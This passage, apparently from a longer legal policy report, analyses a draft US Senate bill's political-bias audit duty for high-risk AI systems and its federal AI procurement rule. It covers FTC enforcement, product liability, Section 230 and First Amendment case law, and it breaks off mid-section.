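An audit report would matter much more under the FTC's proposed reading of its powers. In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the agency to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models. The order gave the agency 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC announced its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July and accepted comments until the end of that month. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

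In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would compare a company's objectives with those that users request or reasonably expect. This is a change of direction, since Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do.

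If an auditor found a guideline requiring a chatbot's raters to prefer answers that favour one party, the audit report would be evidence of an ideological objective. The FTC would still have to show that the company had concealed the objective and that it mattered to users. An unintended lean from the training data fits the theory less well, because there is no objective to disclose. But the company would know about the lean after the audit, and the FTC could argue that selling the chatbot without a warning had become deceptive. The audit could therefore lead to a case about the chatbot's outputs, even though the duty penalises only a missing or dishonest audit.

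Despite the emphasis on disclosure, being open about a chatbot's politics may not protect its maker. Gab's Arya is openly conservative but often presented only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test, so a customer who wanted a conservative chatbot could complain of being misled.

It is also unclear which adjustments the FTC would call ideological. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the theory could cover training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. Many developers would regard that as ordinary safety work.

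The FTC's proposal would not bind courts, and a first violation of Section 5 would still usually bring no civil penalty. Little case law supports the proposal either. The think tank TechFreedom pointed out in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have led to a decision on the merits. By contrast, the agency's 1983 statement on deception summarised established law. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

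### Who else could sue

State attorneys general, rejected job applicants and politicians whom a chatbot has treated unfairly could not sue under Section 801. If the FTC did nothing about a missed audit, nobody else could use the section to force the audit to happen.

Some state laws might provide a way around this. Florida's consumer protection law, for example, lets private plaintiffs base claims on violations of FTC rules. A plaintiff could argue that a missed audit qualifies, since section 801(c) treats it as a rule violation, but would still have to show that the missed audit caused a loss, which would be difficult.

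Two other parts of the draft allow more people to sue:

| | Chatbot duty of care (Title I) | Product liability (Title VII) | Political bias audit (Title VIII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | FTC and state attorneys general | US and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals | FTC |
| Main grounds | Carelessness that causes foreseeable harm to users | A careless or dangerous design, a missing warning or a broken promise | A missing, obstructed or unreported audit, or missing staff training |
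| Money at stake | FTC penalties, and damages in state suits | Damages, and penalties in the US Attorney General's suits | FTC penalties |

Under Title I, a state attorney general would normally have to notify the FTC before suing, and could not sue a company while the FTC already had a case against it over the same violation. The clause lets states sue a "covered platform", but Title I places its duty on chatbot developers and never defines the term. A developer would raise this in its defence.

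Title I would do little about political slant. It covers harm to a chatbot's users, so it wouldn't have helped Blackburn when Gemma invented an accusation against her in an answer to someone else. A user could claim that a slanted answer was itself harmful, but much would depend on the safeguards the FTC wrote into its rules.

### Could a biased output be a defective product?

Title VII, which incorporates a separate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems much like other products. A claimant could sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care in designing a system caused harm, which is defined to include "financial or reputational injury". The claimant would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk.

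A job applicant might well meet these conditions if screening software rejected them after scoring Republican campaign volunteers lower. The lost wages are a financial injury, and the developer could have trained the software to ignore campaign work. Title VII doesn't mention politics, but a company could still have to pay for political bias under it. Section 801 only requires an auditor to look for that bias.

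Starbuck's complaints about invented crimes would also fit the definition of harm, but he would probably still have to prove actual malice in a claim under Title VII. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure avoid that requirement by suing for emotional distress instead of libel. The same reasoning should apply to a product liability claim over a false statement.

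A suit over a chatbot's political slant would be much weaker if the chatbot made no false statement and nobody lost a job. The draft's Title VII counts "distortion of a person's behavior" as harm if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. However, a voter would have to prove that the slant had changed their own behavior. Experiments can show that models sway people on average, but not that a model changed a particular person's vote.

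#### Is section 801 a safety statute?

Under Title VII, a court must treat an AI system that doesn't comply with an applicable "product safety statute" as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. A claimant might argue that section 801 is such a statute, because its definition of a high-risk system mentions health and safety. Title VII's definition of a product's design also includes "auditing", which suggests that skipping a required audit could be a design fault.

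The argument against this is stronger. The shortcut applies when the product fails to comply, but section 801 regulates the provider's conduct and sets no standard for the system's behaviour. Its stated purpose is to detect discrimination, which people do not usually think of as product safety. Even if a court applied the shortcut, the claimant would have to prove that the defect caused the harm, and a screener that was never audited may still be fair. No court has considered this wording.

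An audit that the provider did carry out could be more useful to a claimant, whose lawyers could demand the auditor's report in a lawsuit. If the auditor had warned of bias against Republicans and the provider had changed nothing, the lawyers could use the report to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the provider had been careless. Providers would know this when they hired auditors, and some would prefer a less thorough one.

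#### The repeal of Section 230

Title III would repeal Section 230 of the Communications Act two years after the draft became law. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. This protection probably doesn't cover text that a chatbot writes. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that it doesn't, but the Court didn't decide the question.

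The repeal would therefore matter most where a chatbot or search tool passes on someone else's words, such as those on a libellous web page. It would remove a defence without creating a new claim, so a user who thought a chatbot was unfair to conservatives would still need a law that made the unfairness illegal.

### How much the FTC would decide

The FTC would decide which systems are high-risk and which organisations must train their staff, and it would write the training curriculum. One set of commissioners could devote the curriculum to bias against conservatives, and their successors could rewrite it to cover racial bias. The agency would also choose which companies to pursue, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to bring a case.

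The President now has firm control over the people making these decisions. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which had allowed such protection since 1935. Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. The only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

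A President could now dismiss commissioners for declining to investigate an AI company or for insisting on investigating one. The Department of Justice, which gets the first chance to bring a penalty case, also answers to the President. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, but this doesn't guarantee dissent when seats are empty. The commission voted 2–0 on the policy proposal two days after the *Slaughter* ruling.

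#### The Media Matters investigation

The most worrying evidence about how the FTC chooses its targets comes from its investigation of Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog. Media Matters had published an article critical of Elon Musk and his social network X, reporting that X had shown big companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand in an inquiry into whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott platforms for political reasons. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the demand included the group's studies of digital advertising, "all data sets and code" needed to replicate them, and its budgets.

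Media Matters sued in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In August a federal judge temporarily blocked the FTC's demand, finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", as quoted by Media Matters. In October the appeals court declined to suspend that order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which is on the other side of politics from Media Matters, said it was almost unheard of for a court to block a demand before the agency had tried to enforce it.

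In April 2026 the FTC withdrew the demand and similar ones to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which also track misinformation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the agency had already settled related claims against major advertisers. The two sides were still arguing about the appeal in May, according to *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026).

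The judge's finding was preliminary and concerned a critic of X, not an AI developer. But the court was assessing the same agency under the same administration, and the case shows that an investigation can be a burden even if it never leads to a penalty. Section 801 would give the FTC a reason to ask any high-risk provider about the politics of its system. A company that suspected retaliation could go to court, but it would probably have a harder time than Media Matters did showing that the agency had no legitimate purpose.

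#### The investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is already investigating two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, without section 801. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency had demanded documents from both about recent safety incidents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes the inquiry as a consumer protection matter. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

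These inquiries show that the FTC is willing and able to investigate large AI companies under its existing powers. They are weak evidence of how it would enforce a political bias audit, because nothing published so far suggests that they concern the political leanings of either company's models.

### Is the FTC the right enforcer?

The FTC has lawyers and investigators who already handle cases about AI products, and it can act without waiting for a complaint. That matters for hiring programs, because an applicant rarely finds out why a program rejected her. A single national enforcer would also spare companies from dealing with fifty state attorneys general who could each define political bias differently.

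Supporters add that accuracy is a proper concern for a consumer agency. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that people now rely on AI for financial, legal and medical guidance, which makes the systems' integrity a consumer protection issue. In *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, a Fox News opinion piece, Elliot (2026) similarly argues for disclosure, saying users have a right to know a model's agenda.

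In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reply that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". They urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal and return to its core work of protecting consumers. Their objection is to the policy proposal, but it also applies to section 801, because the FTC would have to decide what counts as an adequate test for political bias.

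The case for FTC enforcement is strongest on simple factual questions that the agency is well equipped to answer, such as whether an audit took place and whether anyone lied to the auditor. The agency's discretion over which companies to investigate is much harder to defend now that the President can dismiss the commissioners at will. This should concern conservatives too, since a Democratic President's FTC could investigate Grok and leave its competitors alone.

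The draft addresses this danger elsewhere. Section 412, on child safety, bars the government from enforcing its duty of care on the basis of the viewpoints that users express. Section 801 has no such safeguard, and copying the clause wouldn't work, because it protects a platform's users and the audit examines the system's own outputs. The bill could instead require the FTC to publish its criteria for choosing targets and to apply them regardless of which side a system favours.

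## Whether the audit duty would survive a First Amendment challenge

If Congress passed section 801, an AI developer could ask a federal court to block it under the First Amendment. The developer would probably argue that the audit forces it to speak about its own politics and pushes it to change its model's answers. No court has reviewed the draft, and the relevant rulings concern other laws, so how they apply to section 801 is an inference. The audit duty looks fairly easy to defend for a program that scores job applicants, but much harder for a chatbot that answers political questions.

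### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Software has no First Amendment rights, so a developer has to show that an output is the developer's own speech or that users have a right to receive it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that both are true. Developers choose the training data and write the guidelines for raters, so a model's answers partly express their choices. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, although its foreign publishers had no First Amendment rights.

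Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody communicates anything when a model generates an answer. The developer doesn't know what the model will output, and the same model can produce arguments for or against almost any position, so its answers can't easily count as the developer's message.

xAI, the company behind Grok, put the case for protection to a court in April 2026. It sued to block a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" in high-risk AI systems. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes training as a series of editorial judgments. In its simplest example, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains a model to name a rival player as the best in basketball. The same methods work for politics, since a system prompt can instruct a model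 to be conservative, neutral or liberal. xAI quotes Grok's own instructions, which allow politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated".

The complaint's acknowledgment that a model learns from its data without human-written rules also helps Salib's side. A political lean that nobody chose or noticed looks much less like a company's expression than Grok's written instructions do.

No judge ruled on xAI's argument. According to National Law Review, the company and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge agreed. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the state replaced the law with a much narrower one on 14 May. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

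The Supreme Court came closest to the issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, but did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Justice Alito, writing for three justices, raised similar doubts. A chatbot falls somewhere between these situations, because its developer sets standards but the model composes each answer in response to a user.

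In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

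A later Minnesota case didn't settle the matter either. xAI challenged the state's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm.

Most judges would probably give some protection to a chatbot's answers about politics, if only for the sake of its users. It would be strange if the government could ban a chatbot from criticising the President just because no human typed the criticism. But users' rights would do little to help a challenge to section 801, because an audit wouldn't stop anyone from receiving an answer.

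### Does an audit regulate speech at all?

The government would reply that section 801 does not regulate AI outputs, so the audit would regulate speech no more than a tax inspection does.

This reply covers only part of the duty, because the provider must also open its records to the auditor and write a report for the FTC. Either requirement can raise a First Amendment problem even if the outputs don't change.

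Requiring a company to open its records usually raises no First Amendment problem, because courts order companies to hand over documents every day. Publishers have slightly more protection. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a libel plaintiff question a television producer about his editorial decisions, but added that a law could not expose the editorial process to official examination "merely to satisfy curiosity or to serve some general end". That remark doesn't bind lower courts, because it wasn't necessary to the decision. A developer could still cite the remark against an auditor who demanded the guidelines for the people who rate the chatbot's answers, if the court accepted that training a chatbot is a form of editing.

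The report is more clearly speech, since the provider has to write it. Sending it only to the government doesn't remove the First Amendment problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, although the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, relied on that decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned confidential reports that companies would have given the state on how online services might harm children. The bill text from Senator Blackburn's office doesn't even guarantee that the FTC would keep an audit report confidential.

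The harder issue is how strong a justification the government would need. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the tests that courts use:

| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
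| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Most disclosure laws pass *Zauderer* review, and very few laws survive strict scrutiny. The choice of test therefore often decides the case.

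In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might owe court costs. The Court narrowed the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered certain pregnancy centres, which typically oppose abortion, to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The justices refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Whether chatbots are biased against conservatives is also controversial.

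The closest precedent for section 801 is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California required large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Like section 801, the law didn't order companies to change anything. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and blocked those reports because they made companies address what it called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies. California planned to publish the reports, a difference from section 801 that helps the government.

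#### California's law on training data

A 2026 ruling on AI is more favorable to disclosure requirements. xAI has also sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to block the law for now. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He thought people might legitimately avoid a model because they believed its training data was politically biased.

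Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse his ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported no decision as of 28 November.

His reasoning fits Section 801 badly in one respect. It treats the training data summaries as commercial speech because customers can read them, but the audit report would go only to the FTC. Congress could fix this by requiring publication, but that would make the compulsion worse, because the company would have to publish its auditor's opinion of its politics.

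#### The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate-reporting laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided panel let the state require big companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Those reports are factual, and the majority stressed that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy.

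The judges found other parts of the two laws probably unconstitutional. One part covered emissions by suppliers and customers, which the reporting company doesn't control. Another required companies to assess the risks climate change posed to their business. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that such assessments involve value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could change it.

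Some of what an auditor would report resembles the permitted emissions data. A refusal rate is a measurement, and anyone who ran the same prompts on the same version of a model should get roughly the same number. A finding of "viewpoint discrimination" is closer to the climate risk assessment, because it depends on a contested definition and the word "discrimination" attributes fault. If a developer had to report how banks and employers used its model, it could also compare that requirement to reporting its customers' emissions.

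Sokhansanj and Arnold draw a similar distinction, though they were writing about AI transparency laws in general, not Blackburn's draft. They think a law that requires disclosure of facts, such as the sources of training data, is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that requires an assessment of possible bias.

A company could also sue in Washington, D.C., where *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) would help it. Congress had required companies to investigate whether minerals in their products financed armed groups in and around the Congo. The D.C. Circuit held that the government could not make a company report, to its regulator and on its website, that its products had "not been found to be" conflict free. The judges considered this a compelled confession of moral responsibility. A company required to tell the FTC that its chatbot discriminates against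 conservatives could raise the same objection, at least if it disputed the auditor's definition of discrimination.

### Would the audit push developers to change lawful answers?

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print free replies from political candidates they had attacked. The law made criticism more expensive, even though it censored nothing, and editors could avoid the expense by not criticising candidates. A law requiring chatbots to treat both parties equally would create a similar incentive, because refusing all political questions might be the easiest way to comply.

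*Moody* applied the same principle to social media. Texas had defended its law as a way to improve the balance of opinions on the platforms. The majority answered that it was not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

Supporters of a neutrality rule could point to *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), in which the Supreme Court let the government require radio and television stations to cover public issues fairly. The Court's main reason was that broadcast frequencies are scarce. No comparable physical limit restricts the number of chatbots, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court declined to extend the scarcity reasoning to the internet.

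But section 801 doesn't demand balance, so a developer would have to show that the audit worked as indirect pressure on speech. It could point out that the report goes to an agency with separate powers over deceptive products, and that the easiest way to avoid an embarrassing report is to retrain the model to pass the auditor's test. The government would want to argue that the audit makes AI systems less biased, but any such effect on a chatbot's answers is also evidence of that pressure.

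The Supreme Court has twice condemned cruder forms of indirect pressure on speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered an insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the suit proceed because an official may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech.

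Both cases involved officials who singled out speech they disliked. Section 801 doesn't specify which answers the government prefers, and ordinary nervousness about a regulator isn't coercion. A *Vullo* challenge to the text alone would therefore probably fail. It would be much stronger if FTC staff hinted that an investigation would end once a chatbot described the President more favorably.

### When does the sponsor's motive matter?

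The wording of section 801 favours neither party, so a developer who wanted to show that the law was meant to help conservatives would need other evidence, such as Blackburn's press release, which complains of bias against conservatives.

Courts usually give such statements little weight. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man who had burned his draft card argued that Congress had banned the practice to silence opponents of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, saying that Congress's supposed motive was not grounds for striking down an otherwise valid law. It reasoned that one member's speech doesn't reveal why hundreds of others voted for a bill.

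There are exceptions. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), courts apply strict scrutiny to a neutral-looking law if the government adopted the law because it disagreed with a message. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court relied on Vermont's formal legislative findings to conclude that the state's law targeted drug companies' marketing because of its viewpoint. The majority in *Moody* also noted evidence that Texas officials thought social media feeds were skewed against conservatives.

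xAI tried this kind of argument against California's training data law, claiming that the state really wanted to root out bias. Judge Bernal rejected it because the statement about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He also saw no sign that California meant to influence what models say. The government would find it harder to defend section 801 in this way. Its sponsor made the complaint about bias herself, and "viewpoint discrimination" appears in the text.

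Even so, a press release from one senator is weak evidence of what Congress wants. The challenge would be stronger if a committee report or the bill's own findings repeated her complaint. Congress could reduce this risk by collecting evidence of bias in both directions, including Grok's strong preference for Republicans in the test on the 2026 midterms.

### Why hiring and lending tools are easier to regulate

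The best defence of section 801 is that rejecting a job applicant or refusing a loan is conduct, even if a computer expresses the decision in words. The Supreme Court explained in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it forces an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

A vendor might answer that its program only gives the employer an opinion and doesn't hire anyone. The Supreme Court has treated some business information of this kind as speech with reduced protection. *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) concerned a false credit report sent to five subscribers. The Court allowed damages without proof of actual malice because the report didn't concern a public issue. A hiring score that only one employer sees is similar.

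*Chiles v. Salazar*, the March 2026 decision on counselling, makes it somewhat harder to defend the audit duty as a regulation of conduct. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the Supreme Court considered whether Colorado's law restricted speech only because the speech was closely tied to separately unlawful conduct, or for reasons unrelated to its content, and that the law met neither condition. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sees the ruling as ending attempts to defend speech laws by labelling speech as conduct.

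Federal law lets most private employers reject someone for being a Republican, and the federal list of forbidden grounds for refusing credit omits political affiliation. So where no state or local law forbids political discrimination, the government couldn't claim that a biased score contributes to discrimination that is already unlawful.

The government would have to argue that section 801 concerns the effect of the score and not any message in it. That argument should usually succeed. The counsellor in *Chiles* only talked with her clients, whereas a low score can lose someone a job. Congress could probably forbid most private employers to discriminate by party, and an audit is milder than a ban. The main exception would be employers with a political purpose. A campaign has a First Amendment right to prefer staff who share its politics, so it would have a good objection if the government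 treated that preference as a fault in its hiring software.

Laws that require companies to report facts to a regulator are also common. The federal government has long made large employers report the race and sex of their workers. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed a ruling that Oregon violated the First Amendment by requiring drug makers to report price information. The court treated the requirement as a regulation of commercial speech. The selection rates from an audit of a résumé screener would also be facts about how a commercial product works. The government would have a substantial interest in fair access to jobs, and the audit duty would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

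### Why a chatbot is different

A chatbot's answer about abortion concerns a public issue and usually doesn't affect whether anyone gets or keeps a job. Any harm from a slanted answer comes from persuading the reader, and the First Amendment protects attempts to persuade more strongly than almost anything else.

Anti-discrimination law also has less reach over expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use such a law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI cites this case in its Colorado complaint. An audit only forces a developer to create a report, so *303 Creative* wouldn't decide the challenge, but it would make a judge more cautious about comparing a chatbot to an employer.

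Under the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions, a required report on a chatbot's political viewpoints would probably face strict scrutiny. After *Moody*, improving the balance of opinion wouldn't count as a valid interest. Informing consumers would count, but the report doesn't reach them. The government could argue that it needs to detect deceptive claims of neutrality, but this would justify auditing only companies that make such claims. In *Sanchez*, California similarly argued that its climate laws prevented misleading speech. The judges rejected this because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change.

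The government would also have to explain why a less burdensome measure would not work. The *Sanchez* judges suggested voluntary reporting or state estimates as alternatives to mandatory reports on suppliers' emissions. Those alternatives are easier to apply to chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish tests of political bias, and a federal agency could buy a subscription to any public chatbot and run thousands of paired prompts. The government's best argument for requiring an audit is that the agency would not see the training data or the raters' guidelines. But section 801 requires the auditor only to detect bias, not to explain it, and prompts alone are often enough to detect it.

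The unreliability of bias tests would also count against the government. The *Sanchez* judges doubted that estimates of suppliers' emissions were accurate enough to justify the requirement. In tests, GPT-5.5 has looked either heavily slanted or nearly the most even-handed model, depending on the method.

Even intermediate scrutiny could be difficult to satisfy. In *Sanchez* the court credited studies showing that companies cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. Nobody appears to have comparable evidence that confidential audits make chatbots less biased.

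The same model can do both jobs. xAI says in its complaint that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications, and concludes that Grok is high-risk under Colorado's law. According to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, the National Association of Attorneys General had described that law as covering predictive systems that make decisions, not chatbots such as ChatGPT. If the FTC classed Grok as high-risk because employers use it, the audit would be easiest to defend if it tested only how Grok handled job applicants. But Section 801 requires an audit "of the system", which could include Grok's answers about abortion.

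### Undefined terms

A developer could also argue that section 801 is too vague. This claim rests mainly on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, under which a law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not let officials enforce it as they like. Courts expect more clarity when a law affects speech.

xAI made the same argument against Colorado. It complained that the state had failed to define "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" adequately, and had left the attorney general, the only official who could enforce the law, to fill in the details. Both objections would apply to section 801 with more force. Colorado at least defined algorithmic discrimination, as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group. Blackburn's draft doesn't define viewpoint discrimination at all, and the FTC would both decide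 which systems were high-risk and enforce the duty.

Some of xAI's other claims wouldn't apply to Section 801. xAI argued that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders, but that limit applies to states, not Congress. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection in how it treated race and sex, which Section 801 doesn't address.

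California's training data law survived a vagueness claim at the preliminary stage. Judge Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" wasn't perfectly clear, but the statute followed it with a detailed list of topics. Section 801 has no such list. He also noted that a law isn't vague merely because it fails to specify factors, and the government would certainly quote that remark to defend section 801.

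The government has other good replies. Courts apply a looser standard to economic regulation, and *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) explains that a business can often ask the regulator what a rule means. The knowledge requirement for FTC penalties would protect a company that was reasonably unsure of its duties. A provider would also understand the basic duty to hire an auditor, cooperate and report.

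It is unclear what the auditor must look for, and again the problem is worse for chatbots. An auditor of a résumé screener could borrow a workable definition of discrimination from employment lawyers, who have decades of experience with it in hiring. An auditor of a chatbot would have to choose between incompatible ideas of neutrality, and the provider could not know in advance which one the FTC would accept. The FTC could remove much of this problem with a clear rule, if a court agreed that Congress had left the definition to the agency.

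### What a court might strike down

A developer would probably not persuade a court to strike down all of section 801. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only some of the ways the Florida and Texas laws might apply. To defeat an entire law on free speech grounds, a challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The audit duty covers software for hiring, education, policing and infrastructure, and most of those applications look defensible.

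A chatbot company would have a better chance if it challenged only the audit of its own product. It might have to wait until the FTC classed the chatbot as high-risk, since the audit duty might not apply to it before then. It would then need to sue quickly, because xAI's delay counted against it in Minnesota.

A judge could also avoid the constitutional issue. When a law has two plausible readings and one raises serious constitutional doubts, courts often choose the other. The bill's definition of a high-risk system allows a narrower reading because it doesn't clearly include general-purpose chatbots. Under that reading, auditors would still check hiring and lending programs for political bias, but not chatbot answers about conservatives like those Blackburn has complained about.

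## The rule on which AI models federal agencies could buy

Section 1601 would allow federal agencies to buy a language model only if its developer had followed a list of "unbiased artificial intelligence principles". A company that never sells to the government could ignore the list. Agencies already follow a similar rule, which President Trump imposed by executive order in July 2025, so there is some evidence of how section 1601 would work.

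### What section 1601 requires

The bill text from Senator Blackburn's office applies the rule to executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and corporations that the government wholly owns. Three of the rule's seven principles require a model to be truthful when a user asks for "factual information or analysis", to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

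The other four concern politics. They are "ideological neutrality", "nonpartisanship", no manipulation in favour of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and no "intentionally coded partisan or ideological judgments" in certain outputs.

The draft doesn't define ideological neutrality. A model with a left-leaning tendency that came from its training data contains no intentionally coded judgment, but an agency could still decide that it isn't neutral. Every current model sometimes invents facts, so a strict reading of the truthfulness standard would prevent agencies from buying any of them.

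Section 1601 leaves these problems to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and contracting. OMB would have 120 days after enactment to issue guidance that accounts for technical limitations and gives vendors some latitude. The guidance would also have to make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. It would list factors for agencies to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to models they build themselves and to other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

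Once OMB issued the guidance, agency heads would have to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. They would have 90 days to adopt procedures for checking compliance. A vendor that broke the terms would get a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it failed and the agency ended the contract, the vendor would pay the cost of taking the model out of use.

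Section 1601 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government or any other person, so a company that lost a contract to a competitor with a biased model would have to sue under another law.

### How the draft differs from the July 2025 order

Most of the rule's wording comes from Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Trump signed it on 23 July 2025. It is easy to confuse with Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, because Trump signed that order on 11 December 2025, the day OMB issued its guidance on the July order.

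The deadlines and contract terms in section 1601 are almost identical to the July order's. The main differences are these:

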